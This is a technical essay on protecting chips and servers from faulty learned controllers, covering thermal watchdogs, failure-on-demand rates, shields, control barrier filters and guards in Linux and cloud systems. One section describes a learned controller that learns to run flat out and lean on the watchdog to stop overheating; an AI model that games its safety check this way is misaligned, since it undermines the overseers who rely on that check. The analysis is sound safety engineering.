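ZeroDVFS's predictions of running time are off by more than 60% on unfamiliar boards. Pivezhandi and colleagues argue that it can still schedule well because it only has to rank the settings correctly. If every prediction were 60% too high, for example, the fastest setting would still have the shortest predicted time.

Two rank correlations support this. Both equal 1 when the predicted and actual orders match and are around 0 when they are unrelated. On the Orin NX, with an average error of 68.9%, Spearman's coefficient was 0.82 and Kendall's was 0.67. On the RubikPi, with an error of 81.3%, they were 0.71 and 0.54. Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so, ignoring ties, the model ordered about 83% of pairs correctly on the Orin NX and 77% on the RubikPi.

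That defence of the scheduler's speed is reasonable but incomplete. A scheduler uses only the top-ranked setting, while a rank correlation covers the whole list. If a model puts the fifth-best of ten settings first and keeps the other nine in order, the scheduler uses the fifth-best setting, yet Spearman's coefficient is still 0.88.

The reward also depends on the absolute size of the predictions. In ZeroDVFS, a setting that exceeds its time or energy target by more than 30% gets the lowest score, −1. If predicted times were all 60% too high and the targets were accurate, even a setting that exactly met its time target would appear to exceed it by 60% and would score −1. Many settings could then get the same score, and the reward would no longer rank them.

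The argument fails altogether for heat. Both coefficients describe running time, and the fastest setting is often the hottest. Even a perfect ranking by temperature wouldn't be enough, because comparing a setting with a limit requires an accurate temperature in degrees. Suppose three settings bring the illustrative chip to 50, 75 and 100 °C, and the model predicts 35, 52.5 and 70 °C. The predicted order is right, but all three settings seem safe under a 95 °C limit, so a controller optimizing for speed picks the one that reaches 100 °C.

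Watchdog trips can also make the faster power setting finish a long job later, even if the controller ranked the settings' speeds correctly. The illustrative chip runs at full speed at 15 W and, by the cube law, at about 78% of full speed at 7 W. But with the 65/50 °C band, a controller that always requests 15 W is in charge only 28% of the time, and the chip runs at 58% speed for the rest. Its average speed is about 70%, which is lower than at 7 W.

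Pivezhandi and colleagues removed runs with thermal throttling from the data for their running-time model. This gives cleaner measurements of each setting, but a model trained on them has no examples of how much a hot setting slows down once throttling begins.

### How the number of trips affects the risk

A watchdog can fail without anyone noticing until the controller next overheats the chip. Safety engineers call each occasion when protection has to act a "demand", and the chance that it doesn't work is the "probability of failure on demand". For a single device with a constant rate λ of undetected dangerous failures, tested at intervals of T, this probability averages λT/2, as in the previous section. *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, restricts this formula to systems with infrequent demands.

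Suppose a watchdog has 10⁻⁷ such failures per hour and a test every year, or 8,760 hours. Its average probability of failure on demand is

10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻⁴

If the controller needs the watchdog once in ten years, the chip overheats without protection about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ times a year (0.1 × 4.4 × 10⁻⁴).

With a demand every day, the same multiplication gives 0.16 a year, which greatly overestimates the hazard. The watchdog fails 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, and each failure can cause at most one unprotected overheating if someone repairs the watchdog afterwards. The hazard therefore approaches 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ a year, 20 times the figure for one demand in ten years. The yearly test hardly helps, because the next demand almost always comes before it.

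If demands arrive at random, d times a year on average, the chance that one arrives between a failure and the next test is

1 − (1 − e^(−dT))/(dT)

Multiplying this by the yearly failure rate gives the last column here:

| Demands | Simple multiplication, per year | Hazard, per year |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One a year | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One a month | 5.3 × 10⁻³ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
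| One a day | 0.16 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, likewise found that the standard formulas for failure on demand become far too pessimistic as demands grow more frequent.

Across 10,000 devices, the first row means about one unprotected overheating every two years, and the last row means nearly nine a year. Most of these chips would still have the manufacturer's protection as a backup to the watchdog.

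These figures also leave out common-cause failures. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) notes that such probabilities can be multiplied only if the layers of protection are independent of each other and of the event that triggers them.

### Low demand and high demand in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, treats rare and frequent demands differently. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, explain the categories as they appear in IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants:

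- In low-demand mode, the protection has to act at most once a year. The usual measure is its average probability of failure on demand.
- In high-demand mode, it has to act more than once a year. Engineers may use either that probability or the rate of dangerous failures per hour.
- In continuous mode, it keeps the process safe as part of normal operation, and the measure is the hourly rate.

Both measures correspond to safety integrity levels from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The example watchdog's 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ is in the range for level 3, but its 10⁻⁷ failures per hour are only in the range for level 2. The same watchdog can therefore drop a level because the controller needs it more often. (The real levels also require evidence about how engineers designed and tested the device.)

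The boundary at one demand a year isn't physical. *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* calls the distinction "somewhat arbitrary", and the hazard in the table above rises smoothly through it. In practice, low-demand systems tend to be well below the boundary. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) gives a typical range of one demand every 10 to 10,000 years.

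*Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) points out that a low-demand claim also limits the controlled equipment and its control system to at most one dangerous failure a year. A designer who calls a thermal watchdog low-demand is therefore claiming that the learned controller overheats the chip no more than once a year. The worst policy in the earlier example trips the watchdog 141 times an hour, so it exceeds that yearly limit in less than a minute.

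This claim is hard to check before a product is in use. *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, by the safety consultancy exida, warns of the same problem in process plants, where more demands on the safety system than the designers assumed can push the risk above the tolerable limit. A learned controller adds to the uncertainty because how often it trips the watchdog can change with a new board, a new program or retraining. The watchdog can at least count its own trips and report when they exceed the assumed rate.

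More frequent tests also help. Lundteigen and colleagues calculate that a safety valve for a gas flare would need about 4 tests a year if it faced 2 demands, but 36 if it faced 20. They consider very frequent testing unrealistic, partly because it wears out the equipment, and suggest counting successful responses to real demands as tests.

A thermal watchdog is much easier to test, since a test may require only a moment at low speed. If the example watchdog tested itself every hour, the hazard with daily demands would fall from 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ a year. This reduction applies only to faults that the test can detect.

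### Wear from repeated heating and cooling

Even when the watchdog works every time, each trip heats and cools the chip. Silicon, solder and circuit board expand by different amounts, so every cycle strains the joints between them, and after many cycles the joints can crack.

Engineers often estimate this with the Coffin–Manson law, which makes the damage per cycle proportional to a power of the temperature swing. For solder the exponent is roughly 2, so doubling the swing makes each cycle about four times as damaging. Applied to the worst policy with a 65 °C trip, the law gives:

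| Re-enable temperature | Swing | Trips per hour | Relative wear per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 °C | 1 °C | 2,609 | 1 |
| 60 °C | 5 °C | 505 | 5 |
| 50 °C | 15 °C | 141 | 12 |
| 45 °C | 20 °C | 87 | 13 |
| 41 °C | 24 °C | 48 | 11 |

A wide band between the cut-off and re-enable temperatures prevents chattering, but here it increases wear, because the larger swings outweigh the smaller number of trips. These comparisons are rough, since joints may recover fully from very small swings and a cycle of a few seconds may hardly warm the circuit board. Changing the band can't solve the problem, because every trip still puts the chip through a cycle. A controller that holds the chip at a steady 60 °C puts it through only one cycle each time the machine starts.

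A chip can hold a steady temperature even close to its limit. During a three-hour run, the system in *ThermE* changed its settings about 3.4 times a minute, but in the two changes shown in detail the temperature rose by only about 0.3 °C from 96.1 °C. Such steadiness nearly eliminates thermal cycling, but constant heat also ages a chip. *RL-TIME* (2025), which describes a learned scheduler that runs backup copies of tasks, notes that unnecessary copies raise the temperature and speed up ageing. A controller should therefore keep the chip's temperature both steady and reasonably low.

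### Training while the watchdog overrides actions

If a controller keeps learning while it runs, watchdog trips affect its training data. Suppose it requests 15 W at 64 °C, but the watchdog trips and cuts power to 3 W, so the chip cools. If the log pairs the *requested* power with the resulting temperature, a controller trained on it would learn that 15 W cools the chip, when it actually heats it.

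The error could spread quickly in a design like ZeroDVFS, which learns a model of the board and generates five synthetic steps for each real one. If the model learned from mislabelled trips that high frequencies cool a hot chip, the synthetic steps would repeat the mistake.

The log should therefore record the setting the hardware actually used. In ZeroDVFS, the watchdog can change the frequency partway through a decision, so the log should also record how long each setting lasted.

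Correct labels keep the board model accurate, but the controller needs a second record to learn that its own request was bad. This record contains the requested action and a penalty for tripping the watchdog, as in the Neural Simplex pendulum experiment.

Without such a penalty, a controller may learn to run as fast as possible and rely on the watchdog to prevent overheating. On the illustrative chip, this is slower in the long run, since constantly requesting 15 W gives about 70% of full speed and a steady 7 W gives 78%. But the controller can learn this only if its training includes the slow period after each trip.

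ZeroDVFS partly accounts for future trips. It multiplies the value of future rewards by 0.99 per decision, so a trip 20 decisions ahead, or about 7 seconds, still counts for 82% of its value. With a factor of 0.9, it would count for only 12%. However, the programs in its experiments last only 1 to 5 seconds. If training treats each program as a separate episode, a program that heats the chip can finish before the trip, which then falls in the next program's episode.

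The temperature reward in ZeroDVFS doesn't discourage trips either. It is at its lowest everywhere above 50 °C, so it doesn't fall any further when a core heats from 55 °C to the 60 °C trip point. The reward for the agent that sets the frequency depends on speed and energy, so a trip lowers it only through the resulting slowdown.

Designers can check whether a controller is learning to rely on its watchdog by recording trips per operating hour throughout training. If the controller's score improves while trips become more frequent, it probably is. Designers should then add a penalty for each trip and recalculate the hazard rate using the new demand rate.

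## How do shields and safety filters differ from a cut-off?

Unlike a cut-off, shields and safety filters leave the learned controller in charge and change only the actions that could break a limit. They interfere less, but they need a model to predict each action's effects, and a wrong model can let the chip overheat.

| Method | What the designer must know | Response to a risky request | Main objection |
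|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed action limit | Worst-case power and worst-case cooling | The setting is never available | Slows the chip even when it is cool |
| Cut-off | Fastest heating rate, and a fallback that cools | The fallback takes over until the chip cools | Interrupts good actions as well as bad ones |
| Shield | Every way the chip can respond to each action | Blocks the action or substitutes another | The model may be wrong or too large |
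| Control barrier filter | An equation for the temperature, with current values | Lowers the power just enough | Wrong values shift the limit, and noise can cause chattering |
| Reachability check | A model, with a range for each uncertain value | Rejects the action and uses the fallback | The calculation may not finish in time |

### Fixed action limits

The simplest protection is to remove every setting that could overheat the chip. The illustrative chip, which has a 95 °C limit, can sustain 14 W in air at 25 °C but only 10 W at 45 °C. If the product has to work at both air temperatures, the designer removes all settings that can draw more than 10 W. This needs no sensor, fallback or handover, so nothing has to react before the chip overheats.

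But the 10 W limit applies even when the chip is cool. In 25 °C air the chip would never get hotter than 75 °C, and by the cube law it would run at 87% of full speed at most. The limit also prevents short bursts at 15 W, although a chip at 40 °C could run at that power for 50 seconds before reaching 95 °C. And the limit stays the same when the cooling gets worse. If a blocked fan doubled the thermal resistance to 10 °C/W, 10 W would heat the chip to 125 °C in the same air.

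### How a shield is computed

A shield checks each action against a table of safe actions that the designer computes in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for controllers that learn by trial and error.

As a small example, suppose the illustrative chip runs jobs at 15 W and idles at 3 W. Once a job starts, nothing can interrupt it for 10 seconds. The controller makes a decision every 5 seconds, in air at 25 °C. The designer then computes the shield in five steps:

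1. Write down the safety rule. Alshiekh and colleagues use temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "next". Here the rule is that the temperature must always stay at or below 95 °C.
2. Build a finite model, which sorts temperatures into bands and lists every band that could come next. The model may include outcomes that never happen, but it must not leave out any that can.
3. Treat the model as a game. The controller picks an action, and an opponent picks any outcome that the model allows.
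4. Find the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can avoid breaking the rule forever. Start with all the safe states, remove any state where every available action might lead outside the set, and repeat until there are none left to remove.
5. Allow an action only if all its possible outcomes are in the winning region.

The one-lump equation gives this model:

| Band now | After 5 seconds at 15 W | After 5 seconds at 3 W |
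|---|---|---|
| Cool (up to 75 °C) | Cool or warm | Cool |
| Warm (75 to 85 °C) | Warm or hot | Cool or warm |
| Hot (85 to 95 °C) | Hot or over the limit | Warm |

A chip that is hot halfway through a job has to continue at 15 W and may exceed the limit, so step 4 removes that state. A job that starts in the warm band can lead to that state, so the shield blocks jobs from starting in that band. A job that starts in the cool band can at worst end in the hot band, and the chip can then cool at 3 W. The shield therefore allows jobs to start only at 75 °C or below.

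This is more cautious than necessary, because a job could start at up to 91.8 °C by the exact equation. One-degree bands would raise the shield's threshold to 91 °C.

However, the wide bands also leave a margin for errors in the model, so a shield with narrower bands needs a more accurate model. If the air is really at 45 °C, a job that starts at 75 °C ends at about 93 °C, which is still safe. With the narrow bands, a job could start at 91 °C and end at 102 °C.

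Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre water tank whose inlet valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. An open valve can add 2 litres per second. Their shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the tank could overflow before the valve could close again.

### What a shield guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield enforces the rule and interferes as little as possible. The shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some system consistent with the model and with everything observed so far.

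Both results depend on the model. The construction counts any behaviour the model rules out as a win for the controller, so if the real system behaves that way, the shield is no longer required to block anything. For a chip, it would be safer to treat a reading the model rules out as a trip and hand control to the fallback.

A shield can act before or after the controller chooses. A preemptive shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if necessary, so it also works with a controller that is already trained. If the controller ranks several actions, the shield uses the highest-ranked safe one.

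When a shield replaces an action during training, designers can penalise the action the controller proposed or give that action the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, the controller never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions. Penalties don't guarantee that it will learn to either, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training in both cases.

Shields have become much easier to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the model from a simulated grid world with a single command and computes the shield once, before training. The user doesn't have to write or inspect the model. However, a simulator defines its world exactly, and no such exact definition exists for a physical chip, so the chip's designer still has to show that the model covers the real hardware.

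The shield's lookup table can also become too large. A table for one temperature in 70 one-degree bands is tiny, and even a small processor can look up an action almost instantly. But if six cores have separate temperatures, there are 70⁶, or about 118 billion, combinations. The designer then has to use wider bands or combine cores, which makes the shield more cautious.

### The control barrier inequality

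A control barrier filter can adjust an action instead of just allowing or blocking it. It uses a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. For the chip, the natural choice is h = L − T, the number of degrees left below the limit. With α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant, the condition becomes

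dT/dt ≤ γ(L − T)

The chip may warm quickly when it is far below the limit, but the allowed rate of warming falls as it gets closer and reaches zero at the limit. Some older versions of the method required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, which would have prevented the chip from warming even from 30 to 31 °C.

Substituting the one-lump equation for dT/dt gives a limit on the power:

P ≤ (T − Ta)/R + γC(L − T)

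The filter then chooses the power closest to the requested one that satisfies this inequality. With a single power setting, that is simply the smaller of the request and the right-hand side. The constant γ determines how early the filter intervenes. For the illustrative chip in 25 °C air, with a controller that always requests 15 W:

| γ, per second | Filter starts reducing power at | Power allowed at 60 °C | Power allowed at 93 °C |
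|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Every temperature | 9.8 W | 13.8 W |
| 0.05 | Every temperature | 14 W | 14 W |
| 0.1 | 90 °C | 15 W | 14.4 W |
| 0.5 | 94.4 °C | 15 W | 15 W |

In every row the power at 95 °C is 14 W, which the chip can sustain indefinitely. When γ is 1/τ, or 0.05, the filter becomes a fixed limit of 14 W. Larger values of γ let the chip use its spare heat capacity for short bursts.

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar adjustment for systems that act in discrete steps. The filter requires h to keep at least a fraction 1 − s of its value from one step to the next. With s = 1, it only prevents the system from crossing the boundary, and smaller values of s make it intervene earlier and more gently.

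### When several parts share the power

If a chip has separate settings for its CPU and GPU, the filter also has to divide any power cut between them. Suppose the controller requests 4 W for the CPU and 11 W for the GPU when only 10 W is allowed in total. An equal split would take 2.5 W from each, but if the CPU can't go below 2 W, the filter takes 2 W from the CPU and 3 W from the GPU.

*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact method for this. If the original request is within the hardware's limits, the method needs at most one pass per input. General-purpose optimisation software has no fixed bound of this kind, which makes it awkward to use on a small processor that must meet a deadline.

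Sometimes no available setting satisfies the inequality. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, derive conditions that rule this out for linear systems. Autenrieb and colleagues test for it at each step, but warn that finding a safe action now doesn't prove that one will exist later. On a chip, the remedy is to check that the lowest setting cools the chip in the hottest air, which every fallback needs anyway. The illustrative chip passes because 3 W satisfies the inequality at every temperature from 25 to 95 °C.

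### Wrong values, noise and delay

The filter relies on the air temperature, the thermal resistance and the power that each setting draws. Suppose its formula uses an air temperature of 25 °C when the actual temperature is 45 °C. With γ = 0.1, the illustrative chip settles at 105 °C, 10 °C above its limit. With γ = 0.5, it settles at 97 °C. Ames and colleagues point out that the condition pushes a system back towards the safe region if noise or modelling errors drive it out, but a constant error can still keep it outside. Using the highest possible air temperature in the formula avoids this error but sacrifices some speed. A cut-off at 91.25 °C doesn't need a value for the air temperature while the learned controller is running.

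Hobbs and colleagues recommend filters partly because their output varies smoothly, unlike that of a switch between two controllers, but Jäger and colleagues consider chattering one of the main objections to filters. Both can be right, because a filter that is smooth with perfect measurements can still magnify sensor noise. For the illustrative chip, the allowed power changes by 0.2 W per degree with γ = 0.1 and by 1.8 W per degree with γ = 0.5. The sensor noise measured on the Raspberry Pi 5, 0.58 °C, would therefore shift the allowed power by about 0.1 W or 1 W, respectively. Since a processor has only a few frequency levels, a shift of 1 W could make it jump back and forth between two of them.

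The problem is worse if the limit protects a phone's case. Power heats the silicon first and the case only later, so power doesn't appear in the inequality for the case temperature. The designer has to differentiate again to bring it in, which amplifies any noise in the signal. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) reports an extreme example in which the filter works through three derivatives of a position, and noise made its commands swing between their upper and lower limits. Smoothing the measurements first stopped the swings but caused a lag, and every run ended up outside the safe region.

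Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* that slow computation can also make a safe answer out of date by the time the hardware applies it. Their filter starts each calculation early enough to leave a margin for the delay. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (2026) found in power-grid simulations that the grid's frequency could cross its limit if the filter was slow or the equipment was already at its power limit.

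However, the amount of computation is a weak objection for a chip with one power setting, because the formula takes only a few arithmetic operations. More complex filters can be fast too. Wabersich and colleagues ran theirs on an electric motor drive that needs a new command every 150 microseconds, and the slowest calculation took 28 microseconds. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that replaces the optimisation with a ready-made formula and changes formulas only when the system moves into a different region.

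### Simulating ahead at run time

Before allowing an action, a reachability check calculates every state the action could lead to from any state the system might be in now. It rejects the action if any of those resulting states is unsafe or is one the fallback can't recover from.

Suppose the illustrative chip's sensor reads 88 °C, give or take 1 °C, and the controller requests 15 W for 5 seconds. If the air could be anywhere from 25 to 45 °C, the chip will end up between 89.9 and 95.9 °C, so the check rejects the request. If a second sensor shows that the air is at 25 °C, the range narrows to 89.9 to 91.4 °C. The request is then safe because the 3 W fallback can cool the chip from any temperature in that range.

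The best reason to check at run time is that the check can use current conditions. A designer who fixed one answer in advance would always have to allow for 45 °C air. Hobbs and colleagues add that when the system or its surroundings change, software can update the values in a simulation without recomputing the whole safe region.

A safety filter can use less computing if it simulates only how the system would behave under the fallback, and only for a limited time. A state counts as safe if the simulated system stays within its limits and ends in a small region that the designer has already proved safe. A longer simulation makes more states usable, but it takes more computing and its errors grow. The filter checks the limits only at points along the simulated path, so it can also miss a brief violation between them.

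Calculating whole ranges avoids relying on one predicted path, but the outward rounding accumulates with each step, as it does when designers compute recoverable regions in advance. Jäger and colleagues also warn that these calculations may miss their deadline on embedded processors. If a check misses its deadline, the only safe response is to use the fallback, so a slow check can cause many needless interventions. A one-lump thermal model needs only a few exponentials, but a model with dozens of hot spots and variable leakage could be too slow for a small processor.

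### ZeroDVFS's uncertainty test

ZeroDVFS also checks actions before applying them, but it measures how uncertain its prediction is instead of whether the action is safe. It makes ten predictions, each with random parts of the network switched off (a technique called dropout), and measures their spread. If the spread is above a threshold, which Pivezhandi and colleagues suggest setting at 0.15, the system logs the prediction and leaves the decision to the *ondemand* governor.

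The ten predictions may differ widely for a program unlike anything in the training data. The test can then reject the action before the chip gets hot, whereas a cut-off can respond only after the temperature has risen. The test also needs no thermal equation or list of possible outcomes.

But the ten results come from the same network, trained on the same data, so they can all be wrong in the same way. Suppose the network was trained on a board with a thermal resistance of 2.8 °C/W and now runs on the illustrative chip, which has 5 °C/W. For 15 W in 25 °C air, all ten passes might predict between 66 and 68 °C, which would be about right for the old board. Because the spread is small, the test accepts the action, and the chip heats towards 100 °C.

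The test therefore depends on the learned model being uncertain whenever it is wrong. Dropout doesn't ensure that, so the test can't support a safety guarantee. Pivezhandi and colleagues could check how well the test works by counting how many predictions it rejects on the Orin NX, where the model's average error is large. If the test accepted most of them, it would be a poor detector of errors even on average.

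During the early period on a new board, ZeroDVFS also sets its reward to penalise cores above 40 °C instead of 50 °C. This may make the controller prefer cooler cores, but unlike the caps on frequency and core count, it doesn't prevent any action.

### A fine filter inside a crude cut-off

The speed of the illustrative chip shows how much each method interferes. In 25 °C air, a controller that always requests 15 W averages the following speeds, by the cube law:

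| Protection | Average speed |
|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 10 W | 87% |
| Cut-off at 91 °C, re-enabled at 75 °C | 89% |
| Barrier filter that holds the chip at 88 °C | 94% |

The filter gains only five percentage points over the cut-off, but it also avoids the repeated heating and cooling that wears out solder joints. With a controller that normally draws 7 W, neither the filter nor the cut-off would intervene, but the fixed limit would still prevent bursts above 10 W.

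Designers can get most of the filter's advantage without trusting its model by putting a cut-off around it. The filter adjusts the learned controller's requests, and the cut-off acts on the hardware after the filter, so the filter can't reverse a trip. A shield or a reachability check can replace the filter in this arrangement. The chip's built-in protection remains as the outermost layer.

The filter's limit must be far enough below the trip temperature that ordinary noise and small model errors don't cause trips. Suppose the filter's limit is 88 °C and the cut-off trips at 91.25 °C. If the filter's formula uses an air temperature of 25 °C when the air is really at 45 °C, then with γ = 0.5 the chip settles at 90 °C and the cut-off doesn't trip. With γ = 0.1 the chip would settle at 98 °C, but the cut-off trips first and the chip stays below 95 °C. The temperature bound still depends only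 on the conditions for the cut-off.

The filter also lowers the risk of unprotected overheating, because the cut-off has to act less often. This assumes that the two fail independently. A stuck temperature sensor would disable both if they shared it, so the cut-off should have its own sensor.

A good filter can also hide a bad controller, because it keeps the temperature steady and the cut-off rarely trips. Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how long the protection is active and how much it changes each command. If the filter starts reducing the requested power more often or by larger amounts after an update, either the controller or the cooling has probably got worse.

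## How has the pattern worked in other systems with learned controllers?

On cloud servers, independent guards have greatly reduced the harm from faulty learned controllers. Similar arrangements exist in Linux and have run in the cooling plants of large buildings. Most of the measurements come from simulations or from faults that researchers injected, so they show what a guard can do but not how often it prevents real damage.

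### Learned agents on cloud servers

Cloud companies run small management programs, called agents, on every server. *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework for agents that learn while they run, and reports tests of three of them on a single server. SmartOverclock decides when to run a customer's processor cores above their normal speed, SmartHarvest lends idle cores to other work, and SmartMemory moves less-used data to slower memory.

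SOL splits each agent into two loops. One trains the model and makes predictions, and the other applies the settings and keeps running when the first is late or broken. Developers have to supply several safeguards:

- A data check discards impossible readings.
- A model check replaces the model's predictions with a safe default while they are poor.
- Each prediction has an expiry time.
- A final check ignores the model and measures the effect on the server, such as how long customers' work waits for a core.

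SmartOverclock's fallback is the normal speed of 1.5 GHz, and the agent can also choose 1.9 or 2.3 GHz. Wang and colleagues injected faults with and without the relevant safeguard:

| Agent and fault | Harm measured | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock: 5% of readings invalid | Lost performance | 17% | None |
| SmartOverclock: model always picks top speed for disk-bound work | Extra power | 268% | 18% |
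| SmartOverclock: prediction 30 seconds late as work ends | Extra power | 36% | 3% |
| SmartHarvest: misleading training data | Longer response times (99th percentile) | Up to 40% | Well under 10% |

SmartHarvest's misleading data came from periods when a customer was using every available core. Readings from those periods can't show whether the customer needed more cores, so the model learns to underestimate demand. Similarly, data from a throttled chip doesn't show how hot the chip would have become at the requested setting.

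SmartOverclock's safeguard against late predictions would suit a thermal controller well. Its second loop waits at most five seconds for a prediction, then returns the cores to 1.5 GHz if none has arrived. If each request from a learned controller expired after a second or two, a controller that hung could no longer leave the clock at a high setting.

SOL also has a useful rule for returning control to a model. A model that fails its check continues to train and make predictions, but SOL withholds the predictions until the model passes again. In Neural Simplex, the learned controller likewise keeps proposing actions while the fallback is in charge. A thermal watchdog could do the same to check whether the controller still requests too much power, which can't be determined from the falling temperature.

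SmartOverclock's final check has the wrong timing for a thermal watchdog. It estimates how much of the time the cores do useful work, takes the 90th percentile over the past 100 seconds, and stops overclocking if the result is too low. If a busy server goes idle, about 90 of those 100 seconds must be idle before the percentile drops. When work resumes, about 10 busy seconds raise it again. Tripping slowly and releasing quickly makes sense when the only harm is wasted electricity. A thermal watchdog needs the opposite, since the illustrative chip can heat from 40 to 95 °C in 50 seconds.

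The SmartMemory tests show why it helps to check the model as well as the result. The agent's target is to keep at least 80% of memory accesses in fast memory. On a workload that Wang and colleagues designed to be hard to learn, it met that target 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% with all of them. The final check alone sometimes took several minutes to recover from a run of bad predictions, while the model check kept the agent from using them. Even with all the safeguards, the agent missed the target 10% of the time, so the target isn't a limit in the sense used in the temperature proof.

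SOL is also less independent than a hardware watchdog, because it runs in the same process as the agent it guards. If that process crashes, the safeguards stop too. Each agent therefore needs a separate clean-up function, which engineers can call to restore normal settings even after a crash.

### Removing a stalled scheduler from Linux

The Linux kernel has a built-in guard for custom schedulers. A scheduler decides which task runs on which processor core, and when. The sched_ext framework lets users replace the normal scheduler while the computer is running. The replacement consists of BPF programs, which the kernel checks before loading. The guard works the same way whether the replacement is a learned policy, code written by an AI system, or ordinary code.

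*sched_ext* (Vernet, 2023) describes a watchdog for the most common serious fault in a custom scheduler, which is leaving a ready-to-run task waiting too long. The watchdog removes the scheduler if a task waits longer than a set limit, which is 30 seconds unless the scheduler's author chooses a shorter one.

The watchdog scans the waiting tasks only twice per limit, so with a 30-second limit a task can wait up to 45 seconds, or 1.5 times the limit, before the watchdog detects it. In Vernet's example the limit was 5 seconds, and the watchdog acted after a task had waited 6.478 seconds. A thermal watchdog's trip temperature has to allow for the same sampling delay.

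The watchdog can get stuck too, because it needs processor time to run. Linux's regular timer interrupt therefore checks when the watchdog last ran, and removes the custom scheduler if that was too long ago. Vernet also added options that make an example scheduler neglect every nth task, so developers can trigger the watchdog on purpose.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class*, every task returns to the default scheduler when the custom scheduler is removed, an internal error occurs, or a user forces the switch with a keyboard command. During the switch, a simple bypass mode keeps tasks running in turns of 5 milliseconds by default. The documentation gives no rule for automatic return, so this is in effect a latched cut-out that lasts until a person or another program loads the custom scheduler again.

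According to the documentation, "system integrity is maintained no matter what the BPF scheduler does". This claim is more credible than ZeroDVFS's similar one because the guard is in the kernel and the custom scheduler can't simply overrule it. But system integrity doesn't include meeting deadlines. A motor that needs a command every 30 milliseconds could miss 1,500 commands during a 45-second stall.

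The watchdog also can't detect a poor scheduler that never stalls. In *Towards Agentic OS* (2025), researchers asked Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to write a simple scheduler. One of three attempts succeeded, and for some workloads the result was slower than Linux's default. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, but a stall watchdog would still leave a slow scheduler running as long as every task ran in time. *MorphSched* (2026), which generates schedulers for particular workloads, notes that sched_ext lets developers load a candidate, observe it and roll it back. They have to observe performance too, because the kernel's safeguards cover only failures.

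### Guardrails for other operating-system policies

*How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes guards for learned policies throughout the operating system. A developer states a property that must hold, when to check it, and what to do if it fails. The possible responses are to report the failure, replace the policy with a conventional one, retrain it, or free resources by slowing or stopping other tasks. Software turns this description into a monitor that runs in the kernel.

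Saxena and colleagues tried one guardrail on LinnOS, a model that predicts whether a solid-state drive will respond quickly. If the model predicts a slow response, the system sends the request to another drive that holds the same data. The guardrail checks once a second how often the model has sent requests to a slow drive by mistake. If the rate is above 5%, the guardrail turns the model off and the default behaviour resumes. Average response times then improved, though the paper shows this only in a graph.

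Their example has no rule for turning the model back on, and a threshold alone wouldn't be enough to make one. Once the model is off, it makes no more mistakes, so the error rate can't show whether it has improved. The system would have to keep the model running in the background, as SOL does. A thermometer, by contrast, can measure the temperature whichever controller is active.

Saxena and colleagues criticise SOL for tying each safeguard to one agent, because several agents together can cause a problem that none of them causes alone. For example, a processor controller and a graphics controller can each choose a reasonable setting and still overheat the chip they share. A watchdog on the chip's temperature covers both without having to identify which one is at fault.

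SIGOPS's *LDOS*, a post by a research team that wants to build an operating system around learned policies, describes the team's 2026 projects Canopy and Galileo, which use formal verification during training to steer learned policies away from bad decisions. That could reduce how often a watchdog trips, but the team also wants monitors at run time. The post also notes that Linux has no general way to swap one policy for another. Sched_ext can swap schedulers, and a thermal watchdog can use the kernel's frequency limits, but many other learned policies would need a new switching mechanism before they could have a fallback.

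### Google's cooling control

Google has used learned models to cool its data centres, where the equipment is much larger and slower than a chip. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different settings would affect energy use and temperatures, and the system picks the most efficient settings that meet its safety constraints.

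The networks run in the cloud, but a local control system checks each instruction against its own constraints before applying it. If the learned system violates a safety constraint, control moves smoothly to a neutral state. Operators can switch to the site's conventional rules at any time. Google also kept the learned system within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. They compare against the historical baseline, so changes in weather or equipment could account for part of the improvement. They don't report how often the fallback took over.

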